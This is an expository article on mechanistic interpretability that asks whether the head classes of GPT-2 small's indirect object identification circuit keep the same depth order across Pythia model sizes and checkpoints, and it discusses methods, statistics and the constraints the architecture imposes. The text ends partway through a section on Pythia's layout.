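# Whether the parts of a language-model circuit keep their depth order across model sizes and training checkpoints

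## The indirect object identification circuit and the layers it occupies

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. A very small transformer may have six layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer such networks. One of the basic things they study is the circuit, a small set of model components that together perform one task. Each component is in a particular layer, so a circuit has early and late parts.

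Researchers usually study a circuit in one model at the end of its training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, point out that this is limiting, because developers often keep training models after deploying them. It is also unclear how far a description of a small model holds for a large one. For example, if one kind of component comes before another in a 12-layer model, the order may differ in a 36-layer model, or in the same model a tenth of the way through training.

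The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is the natural test case. Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked it out in OpenAI's 12-layer GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls it the most studied circuit in any language model.

### Layers, the residual stream and attention heads

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads and adds to. If $x_i$ is the residual stream on entry to layer $i$, the layer produces

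$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i) + m_i,$$

where $h_{i,j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in layer $i$, and $m_i$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token position separately. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the token with the highest logit is the model's best guess.

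Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. A head in layer 9 can therefore use anything that layers 0 to 8 have written, but nothing from layer 10. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they can't use each other's output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) relies on this in an experiment on the IOI circuit, where a change to two heads in layer 9 can reach the circuit's heads in layers 10 and 11, but no other heads in layer 9 or below.

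Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. What a head does falls into two parts, which Elhage and colleagues treat as separate circuits of their own. One part settles where the head looks. The head computes a query vector at the current position $a$ and a key vector at each position $b$ up to and including it, and the match between them,

$$x_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_b,$$

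determines how much attention $a$ pays to $b$ (a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one). The other part settles what the head copies. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts something from the residual stream at $b$, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes it into the residual stream at $a$. One can know exactly where a head looks and still have no idea what it copies.

An earlier head can influence a later one by changing its queries, keys or values. Changes to the queries or keys affect where the later head attends, and changes to the values affect what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues call these query, key and value composition, and the IOI circuit uses all three.

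### The task

The model receives a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". John, the subject (S), appears twice, and Mary, the indirect object (IO), appears once. Besides Mary's position, four token positions matter: the first "John" (S1), the token after it (S1+1, here "and"), the second "John" (S2), and the final "to", where the model makes its prediction.

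Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure is the logit difference, the score for the correct name minus the score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

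A model can solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. GPT-2 small depends on the repetition. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, so that both names were repeated, the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases. An extra mention of John in the same place did not hurt performance (the logit difference was 3.64, with 0.4% errors).

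### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards to find the circuit, starting with the heads that directly affect the output and then looking for the heads that affect those. They used path patching, which replaces the signal between two components with the signal from an altered sentence. The circuit is easier to follow in the order the model runs it.

*Previous-token heads* attend from each token to the one before it. In the first step, they record in the residual stream at "and" that "John" came before it.

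Two kinds of head detect the repetition at the second "John". *Duplicate-token heads* attend directly to the first "John". *Induction heads* attend to the "and" that followed it, because the previous-token heads have marked that token, a mechanism called key composition. In ordinary text, an induction head then raises the score of the token it attends to, which helps the model repeat earlier phrases. This circuit instead uses the head's output as a pointer to the position of the first "John".

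Wang and colleagues showed experimentally that the duplicate-token and induction heads output a pointer, not a copy of the name. When they replaced this output with output from sentences with different position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by making the same change one stage later. Output from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. They did not establish how the heads encode the position, and they omitted some checks on the weights for lack of time.

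*S-inhibition heads* attend from the final token to the second "John" (with an average weight of 0.51) and move information from there to the final token by value composition. Their output contains a position signal for where the first "John" stood and a token signal for the name itself. Wang and colleagues inverted each signal separately. Inverting the token signal cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while inverting the position signal pushed it to −0.99, so that the model favoured "John". The results fit the formula $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$ fairly well, where each variable is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for an inverted one, so the position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal.

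*Name-mover heads*, also at the final token, complete the task by copying whichever earlier name they attend to. The S-inhibition heads modify their queries to reduce their attention to "John", which leaves "Mary" with an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that name-mover heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens directly through the heads' value and output matrices. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

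*Negative name-mover heads*, one of two further classes near the output, also attend to the name but lower its score. Wang and colleagues guessed that they hedge the model's predictions. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a more exact account, in which both heads in this class lower the score of a token that the model already predicts and that appears earlier in the text. "Copy-suppression head" is the better name for the class, because these heads can help or hurt performance on the task. Tigges and colleagues found that they help with IOI in the Pythia family of language models, described in the second half of this section, because they lower the score of the wrong name.

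Wang and colleagues found the *backup name-mover heads* by accident. When they disabled all three name movers to see whether they had missed any, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. They suspected the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

### The heads and their layers

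An appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper lists all 26 heads by class. In the table, layers and heads are numbered from 0, and "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, so 0.1 and 0.10 are different heads. Relative depth is the layer index divided by 11, the index of GPT-2 small's last layer.

| Head class | Heads | Layers | Relative depth | Active at | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0–3 | 0.00–0.27 | second "John" | position of the first "John" |
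| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2–4 | 0.18–0.36 | token after the first "John" | which token came before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5–6 | 0.45–0.55 | second "John" | position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7–8 | 0.64–0.73 | final token | position and identity of the name to avoid |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9–10 | 0.82–0.91 | final token | higher score for "Mary" |
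| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | 9–11 | 0.82–1.00 | final token | usually a name, when the name movers are disabled |
| Negative name-mover (copy-suppression) | 10.7, 11.10 | 10–11 | 0.91–1.00 | final token | lower score for "Mary" |

The classes in the middle of the table share no layers. Induction heads occupy layers 5 and 6, S-inhibition heads occupy layers 7 and 8, and name movers start in layer 9. The classes at each end of the table overlap. Duplicate-token head 3.0 falls between previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 in depth, so neither class strictly precedes the other, and all three classes that act on the output have members in layer 10. GPT-2 small therefore gives a sequence of four bands to compare with other models (repetition and previous-token detectors, induction, S-inhibition, output heads), not a strict ranking of seven classes.

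Some entries are also weaker than others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues label them "fuzzy". The researchers included these heads because they affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads, whereas the clear cases affect the values. The eight backup heads are those with an effect above 2% after the name movers are removed, a cutoff the researchers describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight resemble ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and 11.2 and 9.7 attend mainly to the subject.

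### How much of the behaviour the 26 heads cover

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. To test whether 26 of them suffice for the task, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each of the others with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. This method, mean ablation, removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes an automated search that supports the core of the list. The search returned nine heads, all among the 26, and those nine (previous-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads) were enough to complete the task.

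The 87% figure is less reliable than it looks. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows that such scores change with how one disables the rest of the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) re-tested the circuit in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. On their version of the score, the circuit recovers 0.956 of the model's performance under mean ablation, but 0.644 when the replacement activations come from individual sentences with three different names.

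Zhang and colleagues also found that the circuit mostly does not make the same mistakes as the model. Under mean ablation, it gives the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Restoring heads that the circuit leaves out, at 63 combinations of head and token position, raised the reproduction of errors to 75.1% on fresh data. GPT-2 small rarely errs on this task, so leaving these heads out barely changes the average score.

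The table describes only the main route to the correct answer. Heads off that route also affect the output, and they may not fall in the same layer bands. The table also omits the MLPs, though the model needs them. When every MLP after the first layer is disabled, the logit difference falls to −1.1. These omissions don't change which layers the listed heads are in, but a circuit found in another model with a different method and cutoff may differ from the table for reasons unrelated to size or training.

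### The Pythia models

GPT-2 small is one model at one moment. To vary size and training time one needs a family of models with saved intermediate states, and the usual choice is the suite that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released with the open research group EleutherAI. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every model processed the same text in the same order, so a given training step means the same data at every size. The text is the Pile, a large collection of English-language datasets. (A second copy of the suite uses a version of the Pile without near-duplicates.)

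| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

The number of layers does not rise steadily with the number of parameters. The 1B model has 16 layers, eight fewer than the 410M model, and fewer heads in total than the 160M model. It is larger than the 410M model because its residual stream is twice as wide, at 2,048 dimensions. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers, as do the 2.8B and 6.9B models. A study of this suite that orders its results by parameter count will confuse size with depth unless it takes care. Comparing the two models in either pair avoids this problem, because their sizes differ but their number of layers does not.

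The 70M model is hard to compare with GPT-2 small because it has only six layers, while the circuit in GPT-2 small has heads in eleven of the model's twelve layers (all but layer 1). The 160M model has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, which makes it the closest point of comparison.

Training ran for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or roughly 300 billion tokens in all. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, one at each doubling from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onward. These cover early training well except for the gap between step 512, at about 1.1 billion tokens, and step 1,000, at about 2.1 billion. If two kinds of head appear in that gap, the checkpoints cannot show which came first.

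Pythia differs from GPT-2 in ways that could affect the circuit's layout. The attention heads and MLP in a Pythia layer process the same input in parallel, whereas in GPT-2 the MLP comes after the heads. Pythia was also trained without dropout, so it should have fewer backup heads if Wang and colleagues guessed correctly that dropout gives rise to them. Each model in the suite was trained only once. Biderman and colleagues considered repeating the runs with different random starting weights but decided against it, estimating that 25 repetitions would cost about 10 million dollars. If a head sits at different depths in two model sizes, Pythia alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the difference comes from size or from chance variation between training runs.

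### Three questions about order

Given one well-described circuit and a family of models to compare it with, the problem of depth order divides into three questions. The first is whether the head classes are arranged in the same order from early to late layers in a model with 6 layers as in one with 36. The second is whether that order persists to the end of training once a model can do the task, even if different heads take over the same function. The third is whether the classes form during training in the order of their layers, earliest first.

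The order in which attention heads form during training need not match their order by depth. A model could develop its name movers before its S-inhibition heads and still end up with both in the usual layers. No published study appears to tabulate the depth of every head class across all Pythia sizes and checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues come closest, with circuits at every checkpoint for models up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, their comparison across sizes sums each behaviour over all the heads in a circuit, which shows when the behaviour appears but not in which layer.

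## How the depth of a head class is measured

A head class can stay in place from one model to another in three senses. It can occupy the same absolute layer, for example layer 8 in both models. It can have the same relative depth, for example 0.7 of the way from the first layer to the last. Or it can keep only its place in the depth order, for example after the induction heads and before the name movers.

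### Absolute layer, relative depth and depth order

Suppose that Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, had its circuit in the same layers as GPT-2 small, with name movers in layer 9. The absolute layers and the order would match, but the relative depth of the name movers would fall from 0.82 to 0.26, and the whole circuit would be in the first third of the model. To keep their relative depth, the name movers would have to be near layer 29.

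Head classes can keep their depth order even when both their layer numbers and their relative depths change. If the same model had induction heads in layer 2, S-inhibition heads in layer 12 and name movers in layer 20, their relative depths would be 0.06, 0.34 and 0.57. Each class would have a different layer number and relative depth than in GPT-2 small, but the order would be the same.

An approximate match in relative depth doesn't guarantee that head classes keep their order either. In a 24-layer model, S-inhibition heads in layer 18 have a relative depth of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Name movers in layer 17 have a relative depth of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Each class shifts by less than a tenth of the model's depth, but their order reverses. Exact matches would prevent this, but they are rarely possible because layers are whole numbers.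 In Pythia 70M, which has six layers, the possible relative depths are 0.2 apart.

The choice of models to compare also matters. Pythia 410M and 1.4B both have 24 layers, so absolute layer and relative depth give the same comparison. They give different comparisons for 410M and 1B, because 1B has only 16 layers and its layer 12 is at a relative depth of 0.80, compared with 0.52 in 410M.

The claim about depth order is the weakest of the three. Even if it held in every model, a researcher with a new model could infer only that the name movers should be in later layers than the S-inhibition heads, not which layer to search.

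### Five ways for two circuits to correspond

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which a mechanism in one model may correspond to a mechanism in another. On the functional axis, components in both models meet the same definition of what they do. On the developmental axis, they appear after a similar amount of training. On the positional axis, they have similar absolute or relative positions. On the relational axis, they interact with other components in similar ways. On the configurational axis, a function occupies a similar region of weight or activation space in both models.

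Any claim about depth depends first on the functional axis, because depths can be compared only once both models have heads that deserve the same label. Absolute layer and relative depth are positional measures. Depth order is partly relational, since it places one class with respect to another. One of Trott's examples of a relational claim is that heads of one kind occupy the layer right after heads of another kind. A claim about depth order is still weaker than a claim about interaction, because a head in layer 3 comes before a head in layer 9 whether or not the later head uses the earlier one's output.

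Formation order concerns only the developmental axis. Results on that axis can differ from results on the configurational axis. In Trott's experiment, previous-token heads formed at very regular times in training but in less regular positions.

Trott also points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Heads in one layer are interchangeable before training, so only the layer number can be compared across models. There is no reason to expect head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6) of one model to resemble head 9.6 of another.

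### Path patching, step by step

Researchers label a head by how the output changes when they interfere with the head and by how the head behaves on test inputs. For the IOI circuit, they interfere by path patching, which needs an original sentence, an altered sentence, one head as the sender and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the residual stream after the last layer. Wang and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

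1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Prepare a new run on the original sentence. Freeze every head at its stored output from the original sentence, except the sender, which gets its output from the altered one.
3. Carry out this run, letting the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute.
4. Save the value that each receiver would have had.
5. Run the original sentence once more with only the receivers set to their saved values, let everything after them recompute, and measure the logit difference.

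The freezing in step 2 isolates a path by preventing the sender from changing the receiver through an intermediate head. The sender can then reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences, and their altered sentences contained three unrelated names.

Different receivers reveal different classes of heads. With the final residual stream as receiver, the largest effects came from the name movers and copy-suppression heads, and with the name movers' queries as receivers, they came from the S-inhibition heads. Using the values of the S-inhibition heads as receivers identified the clear induction and duplicate-token heads, and using the keys of the induction heads identified the previous-token heads.

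A sender can affect only receivers in later layers, so this search can label a head "S-inhibition" only if it comes before at least one name mover. Part of the depth order is therefore built into the labels.

### Scores for attention and copying

Path patching shows that a head matters, and scores help to establish what it does. Three of the scores measure attention alone. Take a sequence of $T$ random tokens, repeat it once, and let $A_h(i,j)$ be the attention that head $h$ pays from position $i$ to position $j$. Each score is an average over positions,

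$$s_k(h) = \operatorname{mean}_i\, A_h(i,\, i-k),$$

and only the offset $k$ differs. With $k=1$ it is the previous-token score. With $k=T$ it is the duplicate-token score, because the same token occurred exactly $T$ positions earlier. With $k=T-1$ it is the induction score, because that position holds the token that followed the earlier occurrence. The duplicate-token and induction averages use only the second half of the text.

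Wang and colleagues used 100 random tokens and found that the scores mostly agreed with the labels from path patching. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the two highest previous-token scores in GPT-2 small. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 3.0 and 0.1 were among the top three for duplicate tokens. Head 0.10 did not stand out. On ordinary text it attends mainly to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name it attends to an earlier occurrence, a pattern that can't be detected with random tokens.

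The copy score measures what a head writes, regardless of which tokens it attends to. It is the top-five test on which the name movers scored more than 95%. The negative copy score is the same test with the sign of the head's matrices reversed. The two copy-suppression heads scored 98% on it, compared with 12% for an average head.

The copy-suppression score, which comes from *Copy Suppression*, works by elimination. Researchers strip a head of everything except copy suppression. They keep only the part of the head's output that counts against the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model rates most likely at that point. Then they compare how far the model's predictions shift under this partial ablation, $D_{\text{CSPA}}$, with how far they shift when the head's whole output is replaced by its average, $D_{\text{MA}}$. The score is

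$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{CSPA}}}{D_{\text{MA}}},$$

which is 1 if copy suppression accounts for everything the head does.

A head's attention score alone is weak evidence of its role. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tried to find the training examples that promote induction heads in Pythia models. A measure of attention alone did this less well than a measure that included the head's value and output matrices. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) disabled the five heads with the highest induction attention in each of several models. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' gain on a repeated block of random text, so in at least one model the highest-scoring heads contributed very little to that gain.

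The choice of test can also change the measured depth of a class. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) lists 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10 as induction heads in GPT-2 small, and 2.5, 2.3 and 1.0 as previous-token heads that feed them. Its induction heads have a median layer of 6, compared with 5 for Wang and colleagues', and its previous-token heads have a median of 2, compared with 3. Previous-token heads still come before induction heads, but both medians differ by one layer even though the model is the same. A one-layer difference between two models is therefore weak evidence that the depth of a class has changed.

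Measuring a class's depth also requires deciding how high a head must score to belong to it. A fixed threshold may leave a class empty in one model and include many heads in another. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) instead averages the induction score over the top 2% of heads, chosen again at each checkpoint. That would be about three heads in Pythia 160M and 29 in Pythia 12B. The group is never empty, which is convenient for plotting a curve but a drawback for measuring depth, because even an untrained model would have a top 2% whose depth could be measured.

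### How Tigges and colleagues found and labelled their heads

Tigges and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence across the Pythia suite. They measured behaviour in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four tasks: IOI, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They then searched for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of the models up to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out the 6.9B and 12B models because of the computation required. Their IOI set had 70 examples.

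Path patching every pair of components at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so they used an approximation, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches another's input. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, use the same method and compute the score of an edge $e$ as a product of two factors,

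$$\phi(e) \approx \Delta_e\,\bar{g}_e.$$

Here $\Delta_e$ is the difference between the edge's activations on the original and altered inputs. The other factor, $\bar{g}_e$, measures how sharply the model's error responds to a small change in that activation. It is a gradient averaged over five steps between the two inputs. A single gradient can be close to zero for an essential component that is already fully active, and averaging reduces this problem.

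Tigges and colleagues ranked the edges by the size of their scores, then tried circuits ranging from a single edge to 5% of all edges to find the smallest one that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Their altered sentence replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John", but a name is still repeated. A head that detects only that some name has occurred twice would give the same output on both sentences, so this comparison would miss it. A comparison with Wang and colleagues' three unrelated names would detect it.

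To label the heads of the IOI circuit, Tigges and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, in three stages.

| Stage | Receiver | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final output | Name-mover | Copy score above 10% |
| 1 | Final output | Copy-suppression | Copy-suppression score above 10% |
| 2 | Name-mover heads | S-inhibition | Removing the position signal lowers the logit difference, lowers the name movers' attention to "Mary" and raises their attention to "John" |
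| 3 | S-inhibition heads | Induction or duplicate-token | Above-average score on the matching test, plus a manual check of attention patterns |

They also computed a ratio at each stage. At stage 2, for example, they divided the total effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers by the total effect of all heads on the name movers. A high ratio means that the known classes account for most of the effect at that stage. They calculated these ratios for models from 160M to 2.8B. For the 160M model they used every checkpoint after the circuit had formed, and for the larger models they used about a third of the checkpoints. They left out the 70M model because it does not learn the task.

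The thresholds are loose. An average head in GPT-2 small has a copy score below 20%, so ordinary heads may pass a threshold of 10%, leaving most of the selection to the causal test. Tigges and colleagues concede that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but defend them because they applied the same ones at every checkpoint. This defence is fair for a study of change over time but less convincing for comparisons across sizes, because the stage 3 condition depends on each model's own average.

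They also say they kept only heads whose removal lowered the logit difference. Taken literally, this rule would exclude the two copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small, because removing them raises the logit difference. Comparing copy-suppression heads between GPT-2 small and Pythia would therefore first require a common definition of the class.

The main limitation for measuring depth is that none of the three ratios includes a layer number. Every head in the circuit could move up five layers between two checkpoints without changing the ratios. Tigges and colleagues define a previous-token score, but their procedure stops at stage 3 and doesn't trace which heads feed the induction heads. The procedure does record the layer of each head it labels, so anyone with the full lists could compute the depths.

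### Summarising a class with several heads

In GPT-2 small, each class is easy to locate because it has at most eight heads and they are close together. In larger models, the heads of a class can be more spread out. The score maps in *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) show one dominant induction head in Pythia 160M, in layer 8, but high scores across many layers in Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B. Measuring depth in such cases requires a single number that represents the whole class.

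The simplest is the median layer. A mean weighted by effect gives more influence to the heads that matter most,

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_h w_h\, \ell_h}{\sum_h w_h},$$

where $\ell_h$ is the layer of head $h$ and $w_h$ is the size of its effect. Wang and colleagues measured suitable effects when they checked whether each head was necessary. With all three duplicate-token heads disabled, for example, the circuit's logit difference was 0.60. Restoring head 0.1 raised it to 1.90, so that head has a weight of 1.30. Restoring head 3.0 raised it only to 1.05, for a weight of 0.45.

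| Head class | Layers of its heads | Median layer | Median as relative depth | Effect-weighted mean layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0, 0, 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Previous-token | 2, 4 | 3 | 0.27 | 3.38 |
| Induction | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.45 | – |
| S-inhibition | 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 7.62 |
| Name-mover | 9, 9, 10 | 9 | 0.82 | – |
| Copy-suppression | 10, 11 | 10.5 | 0.95 | 10.46 |

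The dashes mark classes for which Wang and colleagues did not disable the same set of heads in every test, which makes the weights hard to compare. In the other classes, the two measures differ by less than half a layer. They could differ a great deal in a class whose heads are in widely separated layers, and either could mislead. For example, if half of a model's induction heads were in layer 4 and half in layer 20, the median would be layer 12, which has no induction heads.

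The share of head pairs in the expected order avoids this problem. Every head of one class is paired with every head of the other, and the share is the fraction of pairs in which the expected head comes first, with ties counted as half. S-inhibition heads come before name movers in all 12 pairs. Duplicate-token heads come before previous-token heads in five of six pairs, or 83%. Name movers come before copy-suppression heads in five of six pairs and tie in the other, for a share of 92%. Unlike a pair of medians, the share shows how much two classes overlap.

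A rank correlation such as Kendall's $\tau$ can compare the order of several classes at once. Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of class pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. By median layer, the order in GPT-2 small is duplicate-token, previous-token, induction, S-inhibition, name-mover. If this matches the expected order, all ten pairs agree and $\tau = 1$. If the expected order instead puts previous-token heads first, one pair is reversed and $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.8$. Neither of these two classes feeds the other in the circuit, so there is no reason to expect one before the other. It makes more sense to leave that pair out than to let it lower the score.

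A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference in depth as large as the one observed. Zhao and colleagues ran one on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and 720 heads, using two-step factual questions, such as one asking for the language linked to the company behind a certain video game. They restored one head at a time in a run on an altered question and measured how much this helped the model recover the intermediate fact (the company) and the final answer (the language). Fourteen heads mainly helped with the intermediate fact and had a median layer of 23. Nine mainly helped with the final answer and had a median layer of 31. When they shuffled the two labels among these 23 heads many times, a gap of at least eight layers in either direction came up with a probability of 0.016. Another 31 heads helped with both, and Zhao and colleagues describe the result as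 a shift in depth rather than a clean separation.

In GPT-2 small, the four S-inhibition heads have a median layer of 7.5 and the three name movers have a median layer of 9. The same test gives $p = 0.34$ here, although the two classes don't overlap in depth. The three name-mover labels can be assigned to the seven heads in 35 ways, and 12 of these produce a gap between the medians of at least 1.5 layers in one direction or the other. The median discards too much information for classes this small. With the share of ordered pairs as the test statistic, no other arrangement is as extreme as the actual one, so $p = 1/35$, or about 0.03.

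Even the smaller value needs careful interpretation, because the test assumes that any of the seven heads could have carried either label, and the backward search rules that out. Zhao and colleagues' test doesn't have this problem, because they assigned labels from two separate effects on the model's answers, without using the heads' relative positions.

### How little a match can prove

Suppose a study finds induction heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers in the same order in a new model as in GPT-2 small. Three classes can fall in six orders, so if all were equally likely, the match would occur by chance one time in six. Four classes have 24 possible orders and five have 120. The labelling method excludes some orders in advance, so a match is weaker evidence of a preserved order than these counts suggest.

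The eight Pythia sizes are not independent tests of the order of the three classes, because they share a basic design and a training recipe, and were trained on the same text in the same order. If they were independent and each ordered the classes at random, the probability that all eight would match the expected order would be one in $6^8$, or about one in 1.7 million. But if some feature of the text or the design fixes the order, eight matches are closer to one observation than to eight. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that results from one family can't show whether other families would behave the same way. Checkpoints are even less independent than model sizes, because each one is the previous one with more training.

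Trott treats this as a sampling problem. A model depends on its architecture, starting weights and training data, so a claim about language models in general would need a sample that varies all three. Nobody has yet defined what a representative sample would be. The Pythia sizes vary the architecture and starting weights but hold the data fixed. Repeat runs of a single size, such as the nine per size that Trott used for four small Pythia models, vary only the random start. These runs can show whether a head class appears in the same layer each time under nearly identical conditions. A difference in depth between sizes means little unless it is larger than the spread among those runs.

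## How much of the depth order the architecture forces

The architecture forces part of the depth order in GPT-2 small, because a head that uses another head's output must be in a later layer. If the same order appears in a larger model, only the parts that this rule doesn't require count as a finding.

### From connections to layers

The argument for S-inhibition heads and name movers is short.

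1. A head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream on entry to its layer, which contains only the embeddings and the outputs of earlier layers.
2. S-inhibition heads work by changing the queries of the name movers, and so where the name movers attend.
3. An S-inhibition head must therefore be in an earlier layer than any name mover it steers.

The first premise holds for both GPT-2 and Pythia, but the second is an experimental result from GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues focused on the name movers' queries because the values seemed only to copy the input tokens, and because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task. The conclusion would be the same for keys or values, since a head computes them from the same input as its queries.

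S-inhibition heads in turn depend on earlier heads. They read the position of the first "John" from the second "John", and only an attention head in an earlier layer can have moved that information there. In GPT-2 small, the duplicate-token and induction heads move it.

Induction heads depend on previous-token heads in the same way, because they can find the token after the first "John" only once a previous-token head has marked it. Earlier research had described another version of the mechanism in GPT-2, which also needs an earlier head, but that head changes the induction head's query instead of its key. Wang and colleagues looked for this version in the IOI circuit and found no significant effect.

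Induction needs a second layer whatever circuit performs it, unless the model is very large. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a one-layer model's size must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are enough even if the head must match several preceding tokens instead of one.

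A bound that grows with text length rules out little for a sentence of about 15 tokens, so experiments with trained models matter more here. In *Attention with Markov*, models with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads when trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, and one-layer models did not. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined a trained two-layer model that solved an induction task with 99.99% accuracy. Removing the first layer's direct contribution to the output, while leaving the second layer's input intact, lowered accuracy only to 99.98%. By the end of training, then, the first layer contributed to accuracy almost entirely through what it passed to the second.

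### The fewest layers each chain needs

Each link between two heads takes at least one layer. If $\ell$ is the layer of a head, the two routes through the circuit require

$$\ell_{\text{duplicate}} < \ell_{\text{S-inhibition}} < \ell_{\text{name mover}}$$

and

$$\ell_{\text{previous}} < \ell_{\text{induction}} < \ell_{\text{S-inhibition}} < \ell_{\text{name mover}}.$$

The route through duplicate-token heads needs at least three layers, and the route through previous-token and induction heads needs at least four. In GPT-2 small, the longer route spans layers 2 to 10, more than twice the minimum.

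These inequalities also limit which layers each class can be in. For example, a head with two steps after it can't be in either of the last two layers. The table lists the possible layers for three model depths, assuming both routes are present.

| Head class | Actual layers in GPT-2 small | Possible with 12 layers | Possible with 6 layers | Possible with 36 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0–3 | 0–9 | 0–3 | 0–33 |
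| Previous-token | 2–4 | 0–8 | 0–2 | 0–32 |
| Induction | 5–6 | 1–9 | 1–3 | 1–33 |
| S-inhibition | 7–8 | 2–10 | 2–4 | 2–34 |
| Name-mover | 9–10 | 3–11 | 3–5 | 3–35 |

In a 36-layer model such as Pythia 12B, the relative depth of an S-inhibition head could be anything from 0.06 to 0.97, so the architecture would not explain a value close to the 0.68 of GPT-2 small. In a six-layer model the range is only 0.40 to 0.80, so a rough match would mean much less.

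### What changes in Pythia

Pythia's parallel layout of attention heads and MLPs lengthens any link that passes through an MLP but doesn't affect a direct link between two heads.

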